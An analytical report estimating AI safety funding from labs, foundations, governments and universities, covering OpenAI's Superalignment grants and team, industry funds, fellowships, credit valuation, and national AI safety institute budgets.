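On 14 December 2023 OpenAI opened a $10 million grant programme for researchers outside the company. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could receive between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment, since one aim was to bring new people into the field. The deadline was 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised decisions within four weeks of that date.

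The programme's first research topic, weak-to-strong generalization, concerns how a strong model behaves when a weaker supervisor trains it, as people would have to do with a superhuman system. OpenAI also wanted work on interpretability, including a possible lie detector for AI, and on using AI systems to help people judge the output of other AI systems. Its other suggestions included honesty, better tests, robustness to hostile input, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. All of these topics fall under the narrow definition of AI safety except robustness, which counts only under the broad one.

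OpenAI ran the programme "in partnership with Eric Schmidt" but didn't say how much he gave. Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Superalignment Fast Grants*, also thanked Schmidt for his support without naming a sum. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* claimed that at least half of the money came from Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures. The comment cites no source, so it is weak evidence.

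### What the tax filings confirm

OpenAI's nonprofit paid for part of the programme. American charities have to list their larger domestic grants, and the nonprofit's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists 14 Superalignment research grants to 13 organisations. The nonprofit reported $7.6 million in grants of all kinds.

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
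| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two grants) | $272,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute, Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
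| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |
| **Total** | **$4,927,000** |

Every recipient except EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, is a university or graduate institute. The median grant was $215,000, and no grant came near the $2 million limit. The grants to Cornell and Pennsylvania match the value of the graduate fellowship exactly, so OpenAI may have paid two students through their universities.

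These grants account for just under half of the $10 million. Oxford's engineering department also won a grant, according to the university's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), so some of the rest went abroad. The nonprofit reported no grants above $5,000 to foreign organisations or to individuals that year, so either someone else paid Oxford or the money arrived later. The company or Schmidt may have paid other winners directly, and OpenAI may not have spent the full $10 million.

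The total number of awards isn't public, but it is at least 15, counting the 14 listed grants and Oxford's. A $10 million budget could cover at most 100 awards at the $100,000 minimum, or about 28 at the average size of the listed grants. Oxford put the acceptance rate below 2%, which implies more than 750 applications even if OpenAI made only 15 awards.

Schmidt's contribution may also appear in the filings of OpenAI's nonprofit. It received $5.02 million in contributions in 2023, compared with $1,611 in 2022 and $4,433 in 2024, according to ProPublica. The 2023 amount is almost exactly half of the programme's total, which would fit the commenter's claim if Schmidt gave through the nonprofit. This link is a guess, because the public filings don't name the donor. If it is right, recording both a Schmidt gift in 2023 and the nonprofit's grants in 2024 would count the same money twice.

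In either case, the company doesn't seem to have paid for the listed grants out of its 2024 income. The nonprofit took in $0.7 million that year and covered the rest from its savings, which fell from $21.1 million to $14.0 million. The $4.9 million therefore belongs under philanthropy. No public record shows whether the company paid for other awards, or how much.

### The end of the team

Sutskever lost influence at OpenAI before the Fast Grants opened. In November 2023, as a board member, he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Some press reports said he was still leading the Superalignment team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he played no part in it after November. In December, the team published a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one.

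Sutskever formally left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

On 21 May Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had never delivered the 20%. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team had received much less through the company's quarterly computing budget. They said OpenAI's leaders also routinely rejected its requests for "flex" computing, extra capacity that researchers can ask for between budget rounds. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer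 Kahn's requests for comment.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X, thanking him and saying the company needed to keep improving its safety work as its models became more powerful. They put more weight on rigorous testing of models under development than on theories about future systems. In the remarks included in Kahn's article, they did not answer the complaint about computing power.

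Leike said publicly that his team had been short of compute, but only unnamed sources claimed that the team received far less than 20%, that executives kept refusing its requests, and that nobody set a way to measure the pledge. The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, since some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Six people who agree are better evidence than one, but they may have worked together and shared the same grievance. They also differed on timing, with five saying the shortage got worse after November 2023 and another saying it had existed from the start.

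OpenAI may have been on schedule even if the sources are right that the team "never came close" to 20%. The team existed for just over 10 of the 48 months. At 5% a year, OpenAI would have owed a little over 4% of the base by then, and less if it had planned to deliver most of the computing at the end. If the promise was 20% every year, though, the sources' account would mean OpenAI was behind.

The refused requests are harder to defend. If OpenAI meant to provide the computing later, it had little reason to keep turning the team down unless it had no spare capacity. OpenAI also closed the team with more than three years left in the pledge. Other groups may have used some of the promised computing for alignment since then, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a total.

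A funding total should not include the pledge at face value, because outsiders don't know how much of the promised computing OpenAI provided. Any computing the team used belongs in the estimate of the company's internal spending for 2023 and 2024.

### Later commitments, and what outsiders can check

OpenAI's later support for outside alignment research has mostly come as grants and fellowships. The AI Security Institute values the company's gift to the Alignment Project at £5.6 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) describes a pilot programme from September 2026 to February 2027 that gives outside researchers a monthly stipend, compute and mentoring. Each fellow should produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper or a dataset.

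OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after a New Yorker investigation reported, among other things, that OpenAI had dropped safety from the main activities on its tax filings. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 gave the nonprofit's mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". The 2024 return left "safely" out of the mission statement but still described alignment and safety research at some length. The mission statement on a tax form is poor evidence of spending, and Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted in Telemundo Nebraska's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, warned that these forms don't capture OpenAI's activities well.

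The Superalignment pledge lacked several things that outsiders would need to check a promise of computing:

| Element | OpenAI's 2023 pledge | A pledge that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A fifth of an unpublished total | A number of hours on a stated type of chip |
| Schedule | Over four years | A minimum for every quarter |
| Work that counts | Alignment of superintelligence, by many teams | A written definition with examples |
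| Evidence | None promised | Records of the computing jobs |
| Checker | None named | An outside auditor who publishes the result |

If a lab pledged 80 million chip-hours over four years, with at least 5 million in each quarter, an auditor could check its job records after three months. If only 2 million hours met the pledge's definition, the auditor could report a shortfall of 3 million, whichever team ran the jobs. Under OpenAI's wording, an auditor could not tell whether the same 2 million hours fell short, because nobody outside the company knows how much compute the pledge was based on or how much was due by then.

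A pledge of a fixed number of computing hours becomes less significant as chips improve and labs grow, so an amount that was generous in 2023 could be tiny by 2027. A share of all the lab's computing would keep pace, but the lab would have to let an auditor see its total, which is commercially sensitive. A pledge could combine the two by setting a minimum share and a minimum number of hours.

No frontier lab appears to have made a pledge that meets all these conditions. Anthropic has come closest, by estimating the share of its research computing that went to safety and planning to let outside evaluators check such figures. But the estimate covers past use, and Anthropic could cut the share without breaking a promise. Cash gifts to other organisations are much easier to check, because the recipient can confirm that the money arrived.

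## Grants, fellowships and credits that AI companies give to outsiders

AI companies support outside safety research by paying into pooled funds, giving money to programmes that others run, hosting fellows, and letting researchers use their models and computers for free. Pooled funds and gifts are usually recorded as cash amounts, though the companies' share is often unclear. Analysts have to estimate the cost of fellowships and free access.

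### The AI Safety Fund

On 25 October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research. All four companies contributed, as did Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn and two American foundations, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, according to the Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023). The Forum doesn't appear to have published how much each contributor gave, so the companies' share could be anything up to nearly the whole fund.

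The Meridian Institute, which was independent of the companies, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. In April 2024, the fund gave its first grants to researchers it had approached, for work on new ways to evaluate models' capabilities and risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* gives no total. The second round took open applications. The fund's *RFP* (2024), which requested proposals on cybersecurity, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year.

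In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum named 11 recipients of AI Safety Fund grants, chosen from over 100 proposals. They had received more than $5 million in total, an average of about $455,000 each (*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Four were universities, and the others included the nonprofit FAR.AI and the British company Faculty AI.

By then the Forum had taken over the fund from the Meridian Institute, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The 2024 call for proposals had promised that the fund was independent of its funders and that criticizing them would not disqualify a proposal. That promise is harder to rely on when the companies' own association holds the money. Applications closed five months before Meridian's announcement, so Meridian may have chosen some or all of the 11 recipients, but the Forum hasn't said who made the final decisions.

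The fund pays only for research on models that companies have already released. It prefers open licences for the results but allows restricted access where publication could cause harm. One early product was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help someone fix problems in virus experiments. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. A similar set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, by the company Nemesys Insights, was still awaiting a risk review in June 2025 (Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*).

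The AI Safety Fund has not closed. Its remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. If the fund raised little more than $10 million, the first round and the unspent money total about $5 million at most.

### OpenAI's and Microsoft's gifts to the Alignment Project

In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process and only allowed the project to fund more proposals that had already passed review.

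The timing supports this claim. The institute announced the gift together with the first 60 grants. By then it had cut more than 800 applications to a shortlist of 101, which expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed (UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). OpenAI's money could have affected how many shortlisted projects received grants, but it probably came too late to affect which projects were shortlisted.

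Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted at the launch that Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, also sat on the project's advisory board. In the institute's account of the selection, the advisory board has no role. Still, future applicants will know that OpenAI is a backer, and some might soften proposals that criticise it even if no reviewer would mind.

Microsoft joined at the same time, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* doesn't give the size of Microsoft's contribution. The fund grew from £15 million to £27 million, and OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £12 million increase. The other £6.4 million came from Microsoft and at least four other new backers, so Microsoft probably gave much less than £6.4 million. One of those backers, Renaissance Philanthropy, also helps to administer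 OpenAI's grant, so an analyst should check that its own contribution doesn't include OpenAI's money.

Amazon Web Services and Anthropic had backed the project since its launch in July 2025, and Transformer described their contribution as computing. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) valued the Amazon credits at £5 million. It is unclear whether the launch total of £15 million included these credits, but if it did, they made up a third of the original fund.

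Companies may not make these gifts again soon. The UK government had planned a second round for summer 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely that year.

### Fellowships

Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week and budgets about $15,000 a month for each fellow's computing and other research costs. The fellows work full-time with mentors from the company, mostly on open models and public services rather than Anthropic's internal systems, and aim to publish their results. More than 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers.

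Each fellowship lasts four months. In 2026 cohorts were due to start in May, in July and in late September or October, according to Anthropic and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. The cost per fellow is

**17.3 weeks × $3,850 + 4 months × $15,000 ≈ $127,000**

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the number of fellowship places for 2026. If each cohort had 30 fellows, three cohorts would cost about $11 million, not counting benefits, office space and the mentors' time. Some of the $11 million would be spent in early 2027.

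OpenAI's pilot safety fellowship lasts about five months. A fellowship of that length would cost about $160,000 per fellow at Anthropic's rates. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to run a comparable public programme for outside safety researchers.

Fellowships are partly a way to recruit staff. Over 40% of Anthropic's first cohort of fellows later took full-time jobs at the company, according to Granted AI, a grants directory that reproduces Anthropic's description. Anthropic also requires projects to match its own research priorities, so an analyst could reasonably record the fellowships as internal spending instead of grants. Fellows with company email addresses may also look like staff in headcounts.

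Some of the research budget may also go back to the company. When a fellow spends $10,000 a month on Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays only for the computing needed to answer the requests, which costs much less than $10,000.

### Credits and model access

The largest company offer to outsiders in 2026 is up to £200 million in non-cash support from OpenAI and Anthropic for the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit. The British government announced the lab on 24 October and is backing it with £100 million of public money. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million in computing and model credits from OpenAI and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic offered up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support.

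The government announced no time period for its own £100 million, and no director, site or start date for the lab (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). The companies' credits have no published time period either, so an analyst can't divide them by year.

Most of this support also falls outside AI safety under either definition. The lab will start by detecting new biological threats and speeding up vaccines and treatments, which may protect people from the misuse of AI but doesn't make AI systems safer. Only support for testing what models can do in biology would clearly count under the narrow definition.

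Companies normally value credits at list price, what a customer would pay for the same use, but supplying them usually costs far less. Based on the prospectus figures for the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on computing to serve customers for each dollar of sales. The rest of the price helps pay for research, sales staff and training new models, and those costs don't rise when a research group uses some free credits.

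Suppose a company gives a research group credits with a list price of £100 million. The group uses £60 million of them before they expire, and serving it costs 15% of the list price. The cost to the company then depends on what would have happened without the gift:

| Without the gift | Cost to the company | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| The group would have bought nothing, and the computers had spare capacity | £9m | 15% of £60m |
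| The group would have bought £20m of use | £26m | £20m in lost sales, plus £6m for the extra computing |
| Paying customers would have used the same computers | £60m | Lost sales at list price |

The gift costs the full £100 million only if the group uses every credit and each one displaces a sale at list price. AI companies are often short of computing, and when they are, the cost could come close to that. The 15% is also only an average for Anthropic. OpenAI's offer includes computing as well as model credits, and a company that rents its computers from a cloud provider pays much closer to the market price for the computing.

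Donated computing is better valued at its cost to the donor, which is the OECD's rule for aid, because the estimates of labs' internal spending also count computing at what the company pays for it. At list price, an hour of computing given to a university would look nearly seven times as expensive as the same hour used by the lab's own safety team.

At 15% of face value, the £200 million offered to the biosecurity lab would cost about £30 million ($40 million) to provide if the lab used all of it. This estimate is fair if the whole offer is model credits, as CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* describes it. The Cabinet Office's list also includes computing and staff time, so the true cost is probably higher.

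Credits can be worth more to researchers than they cost the company, especially when they include access to a model that outsiders can't buy. But the group in the example might never have spent £60 million of its own money on models, so list price isn't a reliable measure of the benefit to the recipient either.

### How the cash compares with internal spending

OpenAI's $7.5 million is the only cash gift here that has a published amount and came entirely from a company. The high estimate in the next table adds several uncertain sums. For 2024, it includes $5 million for the AI Safety Fund's first round and $5 million in case OpenAI paid for the Fast Grants missing from its nonprofit's tax filing. For 2025, it includes the fund's second round and two Anthropic cohorts of 30 fellows. For 2026, it includes three more cohorts of that size and the £6.4 million limit for Microsoft, about $8.6 million.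 The estimate overstates companies' share of the AI Safety Fund by counting all of it as their money.

| Year | Published company cash | High estimate | Internal safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None | $10m | No comparable estimate |
| 2025 | None | $13m | $230m–$290m, for Anthropic's computing alone |
| 2026 | $7.5m | $27m | $1.1bn–$2.5bn, for four companies |

In 2026, published cash gifts equal 0.3% to 0.7% of the companies' estimated internal spending, and the high estimate is at most 2.5%. The number of fellows is a guess, but tripling it would still leave the total below 5%.

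The published cash equals 2% of the estimated $360 million cost of the companies' safety staff, excluding computing, and the high estimate equals about 8%. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project would pay for about eight of those staff for a year, at the pay and overhead assumed for them.

The figures leave out OpenAI's fellowship and a study of whether access to an AI model helps novices carry out a laboratory procedure. The Frontier Model Forum is funding the study with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, and neither funder's share is public. The figures also leave out credits and computing. NVIDIA's pledge to British research alone, at $50 million a year, would exceed all the cash in the high estimate for 2026, although little of it could have reached researchers by the end of the year.

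## Government AI safety institutes and their budgets

Governments pay for AI safety by running their own institutes and by funding research elsewhere. The institutes test or study advanced AI, and most were founded in 2023 or later. Britain publishes the most useful figures, with a planned budget for each year to 2030.

### The UK institute from 2023 to 2026

In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are the large, general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. The taskforce was supposed to make these models safe and reliable and to build up Britain's own ability to develop and use them, so only part of the money was clearly for safety. The announcement gave no yearly breakdown, but if the money covered the two financial years to March 2025, it averaged £50 million a year.

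The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government promised to hold the institute's funding at the 2024/25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so its funding comes from the department's budget.

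Research plans from DSIT (2025) give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, or £240 million over those four years. A footnote says the money is to "maintain current operations", but the department doesn't explain why these should cost less after the first year. The budget falls by 9% in 2026/27 and then doesn't rise with inflation. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about a sixth less than £66 million did in 2025/26. The department's whole research budget was due to grow faster than inflation, and the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs risky long-term projects, was due to rise from £184 million to £400 million.

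DSIT warns that its figures are a guide and may not match the year-end accounts, because it can move money between years and take it from programmes that underspend.

The government also announced the £240 million more than once. It was part of a £2 billion allocation for the government's AI plan in the June 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* included the same sum that October. Adding the two announcements together would wrongly credit the institute with £480 million.

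Multi-year funding can also be mistaken for annual funding. An opinion piece in Mint describes the £240 million as government funding the institute received in 2025, though it also gives the annual budget of about £66 million. The £240 million covers the four years from April 2026, so none of it was for 2025. Recording it as 2025 funding would overstate the institute's budget for that year by a factor of 3.6.

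British financial years run from April to March, so the 2026 total is a quarter of the £66 million for 2025/26 plus three quarters of the £60 million for 2026/27. That gives £61.5 million, about $82 million. Most of 2025 falls in the 2025/26 financial year, so £66 million, or $88 million, is a reasonable estimate for 2025.

### The October 2026 increase

After a year, the government dropped its plan to hold the institute's budget flat. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards. The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the money in the Budget on 28 October. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the wider package to recent security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.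 The technology trade association techUK had also asked for extra money for the institute in its Budget proposals.

The Treasury's statement doesn't give the years that the £120 million covers, though it allocates £23 million "over the next three years" to the AI Economics Institute, which studies the effects of AI on jobs and growth. The table shows what the institute would receive if the £120 million were added to the plan from October 2025, under three assumptions about its timing.

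| Financial year | Plan of October 2025 | £120m over four years | £120m over three years | £120m over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66m | £66m | £66m | £66m |
| 2026/27 | £60m | £90m | £60m | £60m |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £90m | £100m | £120m |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £90m | £100m | £120m |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £90m | £100m | £60m |
| **Total, 2026/27 to 2029/30** | **£240m** | **£360m** | **£360m** | **£360m** |

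The new money most likely covers the three years from April 2027 to March 2030. The Budget came more than halfway through the 2026/27 financial year, which left little time to spend new money before April 2027, and the department's research plans end in March 2030. This would raise the institute's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year, an increase of two thirds. The evidence is weak, and the next edition of DSIT's plans could show a different pattern.

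The four-year average is more certain. If the institute spends all of the new £120 million by March 2030 and the department leaves the original plan unchanged, the average will be £90 million a year, regardless of when the institute spends the new money. That is 50% more than the plan and about a third more than the institute received in 2025/26. None of the increase should count towards 2026 until the government shows that it has paid some of it out.

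### The United States

The US Department of Commerce announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center still tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

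US agencies can spend only what Congress appropriates, so presidential requests and bills authorising a programme don't count towards a funding total. For the 2024 fiscal year, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration requested roughly $50 million for 2025, but Congress instead passed a law that kept most agencies near their previous level. Bills to give the institute a permanent legal basis advanced in committee in 2024 but did not become law.

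The $10 million was also a maximum ("up to"), so NIST could have spent less. The center has apparently grown little since then, as Mint still reports its funding as $10 million a year. That is an eighth of the £60 million ($80 million) that Britain had planned for its institute, and it will be about a thirteenth if the British budget rises to £100 million.

The actual gap between the two governments' spending is probably smaller. In November 2024 the American institute set up a taskforce to test models for national security risks, with staff from the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, among others. Those departments pay for the staff's time and laboratories from their own budgets, so the $10 million is a minimum for federal spending on testing advanced models. Nobody has published the rest. Britain's figure may also leave out work by its intelligence agencies.

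### Other national institutes

Outside Britain and the United States, most published figures are the sums that governments announced when they set up their institutes. Canada's 2024 federal budget gave the country's institute C$50 million over five years, out of a C$2.4 billion package that went mainly to computing. The European Commission gave its AI Office initial funding of €46.5 million in 2024. Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre its national institute. The government had launched this university research centre in 2022 with S$50 million. Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 included A$29.9 million for a new institute. India's five-year national AI programme, approved in 2024, set aside about ₹205 million for "safe and trusted AI".

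| Body | Announced sum | Years covered | Annual equivalent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £240m, plus £120m | Four, if it spends everything by March 2030 | £90m ($120m) | DSIT and HM Treasury |
| US CAISI | $10m | One | $10m | Mint |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m | No period given | At most €46.5m ($54m) | European Commission |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50m | About five | S$10m ($8m) | Launch announcement |
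| Canadian institute | C$50m | Five | C$10m ($7m) | Federal budget |
| Australian institute | A$29.9m | Four (assumed) | A$7.5m ($5m) | National AI Plan |
| India's safe AI programme | ₹205m | Five | ₹41m ($0.5m) | National AI programme |

The dollar amounts are approximate, and some governments may have changed their budgets since. Even so, Britain's planned spending exceeds the total of the other six rows, which fits Mint's description of the British institute as the best-funded of its kind.

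Japan, South Korea and France are missing because their institutes are harder to separate from other public bodies. Japan's is part of its Information-technology Promotion Agency, and South Korea's belongs to a large state electronics research institute. France's institute mainly coordinates work by existing agencies. If only the host agency's budget is available, the table should have a gap, since the agency's full budget would greatly overstate the institute's funding.

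The European figure needs the most care because the AI Office, besides studying safety, also enforces the EU's AI Act on the companies that make general-purpose models. In 2024 the Commission planned for the office to have five units and about 140 staff. One unit covered safety, and the others covered regulation and compliance, robotics, innovation policy and uses of AI for the public good. An equal split of the €46.5 million would give the safety unit about €9 million, roughly the same as Canada's or Singapore's institute.

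Some enforcement would still count under the narrow definition, which includes policy work on severe risks. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Officials who check that work are doing AI safety, while those who check whether a company has published a summary of its training data mostly are not. The office doesn't appear to publish a split between the two kinds of enforcement, so a range from €9 million to €46.5 million is more accurate than either figure alone.

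Standards cause a milder version of the same problem. A standard for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen fits the narrow definition, while one for describing datasets fits at most the broad definition. CAISI and the British institute both work on standards, but their budgets are mainly for advanced AI, so an analyst can reasonably count them in full. Singapore's centre also studies ways to analyse private data without exposing it, so counting its full S$10 million a year would probably overstate a narrow total.

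### What an institute's money buys

Researchers and engineers are a large part of the cost, and they are much cheaper in government than in a frontier lab. The British institute has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 for its most senior researchers. Suppose the average is £110,000 and that taxes, the civil service's generous pensions and other overheads add 40%. Each person then costs about £154,000, or $205,000, which is about a fifth of the $960,000 estimated earlier for a safety employee at a lab.

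At that cost, £60 million would pay for about 390 people if the institute spent it on nothing else, compared with about 83 at the labs' rate. Comparing budgets therefore understates how much work a government institute can do relative to a lab, though the lower pay also makes it harder to hire and keep people the labs want.

The institute also pays to test the most powerful models before companies release them. According to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest generation in October, after work with the developers and the American government. A test needs people to write the tasks, computing power to run the model through them many times, and often outside experts to judge the answers.

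In a hypothetical test of 200 tasks, six people spend two months building and running the test, which costs about $205,000 in staff time. The model attempts each task ten times. If each attempt uses $15 of computing, the computing costs $30,000, far less than the staff time. If the tasks are long enough that the model works on its own for hours and uses $500 of computing per attempt, the computing costs $1 million. As models take on longer tasks, an institute with a flat budget can therefore afford fewer tests, even if its staff and their pay don't change.

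The British institute can use the AI Research Resource, a set of national supercomputers that the government funds separately and plans to expand twentyfold. The full cost of the institute's work includes its share of the cost of these supercomputers, but no published budget appears to give that share. Companies also give the institute access to their models.

The rest of the budget pays for contractors, managers, offices and grants to outside researchers. A funding total should not count those grants twice.

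### Safety money beside security money

Governments often announce AI safety and national security spending together. The Treasury's statement of 24 October listed the institute's £120 million under "AI Security" with three other items: £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, and £70 million for a centre to look for weak points in the computer systems of critical infrastructure. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) adds all four items to get "£415m+ for AI security initiatives", which includes £295 million for the three other items.

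Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that act outside their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and local authorities. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) gives the Budget's total for cyber defence as £154 million, which equals the sum of £60 million for the shield, £70 million for the centre and £24 million for public services.

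| Item | Amount | What it pays for | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing AI systems, research and standards | Yes | Yes |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Finding and stopping AI systems that escape their controls | Arguable | Yes |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Detecting outbreaks and developing medical countermeasures | No | Mostly no |
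| Infrastructure vulnerability centre | £70m | Finding flaws in important computer systems | No | Mostly no |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Using AI to defend against cyberattacks | No | Small part |
| Public service cyber security | £24m | Protecting hospitals, schools and councils | No | No |
| **Total** | **£479m** | | **£120m–£160m** | **£160m and upwards** |

An analyst can sort these items by whether the money pays to study or control AI systems, or to protect something else from attack. The narrow definition includes money the AI Security Institute spends testing whether a new model can find a flaw in a power station's software. If the new centre uses the same model to find that flaw and help the operator fix it, that is cyber security spending. Both reduce the harm that a criminal with a powerful model could do, but only the Institute's test measures how dangerous the model is.

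The agentic security unit is harder to classify. It deals with AI that behaves in ways its makers did not intend, which is close to the centre of the narrow definition. However, it will mostly respond to incidents, and the definition covers research, testing and policy. The unit would be doing safety research if it also worked out why systems ran out of control, rather than only shutting them down. The published descriptions include monitoring, investigation and response, so counting part of the £40 million would be reasonable once the unit reports how it divides its time.

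The Cyber Shield raises the opposite difficulty, because it will defend critical systems with AI agents that could themselves need safety work. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) points out that the government hasn't said how far the tools will act without human oversight. Part of the £60 million will go towards planning a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out such tools. If the sandbox also tests whether the agents stay within their limits, it belongs under the broad definition. The government hasn't said how much the sandbox will cost.

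If the cyber money counted as AI safety funding because it deals with harm from AI, ordinary security budgets at banks and hospitals would count too once attackers began to use AI. The total would then be a poor measure of how much work goes into making AI systems safe. The cyber money arguably deals with harm from AI as directly as the institute does, since AI tools have recently found hundreds of unknown flaws in public systems and attackers can use similar tools. That is a good argument for spending the money, but it doesn't settle what counts as AI safety funding.

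Counting only items labelled "security" can also miss money. The Treasury put another £60 million into a scheme that buys research from British AI companies, and listed it under support for home-grown industry. The scheme covers health care as well as "AI security, assurance and safe adoption", so some of the money probably fits the broad definition. According to techUK, the scheme's total is £80 million. Neither source gives the amount that will go to AI security and assurance.

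Counting too many items over too few years can greatly overstate annual government funding for AI safety. Treating the whole £479 million as one year of AI safety money gives about $640 million, more than the corrected $507 million that foundations and private donors gave in 2025. Counting only the institute's £120 million and spreading it over three years gives about $53 million a year, roughly a twelfth of the $640 million figure.

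## Public research grants and university money

AI safety research at universities relies on outside grants and on the universities' own income, which covers professors' salaries, doctoral studentships, buildings and equipment. Funders usually announce their grants, but universities' own spending on AI safety rarely leaves a clear record, because nobody publishes how many hours a professor spends on alignment.

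Grant rules can further obscure how much universities contribute. The National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) call for proposals barred applicants from including voluntary university contributions in their budgets. If a university paid for some of a professor's time anyway, the award record would not show it.

Studentships have a similar gap. The AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that the fund would pay all eligible costs, including some overheads, but not a full four-year PhD. If a four-year PhD costs £40,000 a year and the student spends 18 months on a funded project, the grant pays £60,000. The university or another funder pays the other £100,000, probably under a heading that doesn't mention AI safety.

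### The main grant programmes

| Programme | Funder | Amount | Awards | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | US National Science Foundation, with $5m from Open Philanthropy | $20m for 2023 and 2024 | 11 in the first round | Closed |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA (UK government) | £59m | At least 22 theory projects and 9 applied ones | Open, for cybersecurity |
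| Systemic Safety Grants | UK AI Security Institute and partners | About £4m | 20 | Closed |
| Challenge Fund | UK AI Security Institute | £5m | No published list | Unclear |
| AI Safety Science | Schmidt Sciences | Over $10m in 2025 | 27 | Continuing under a new name |

The National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program offered up to $800,000 for projects of up to three years, and up to $1.5 million for four-year projects that tested their methods on a working system. In the first round it gave $10.9 million to 11 university-led projects, according to *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*.

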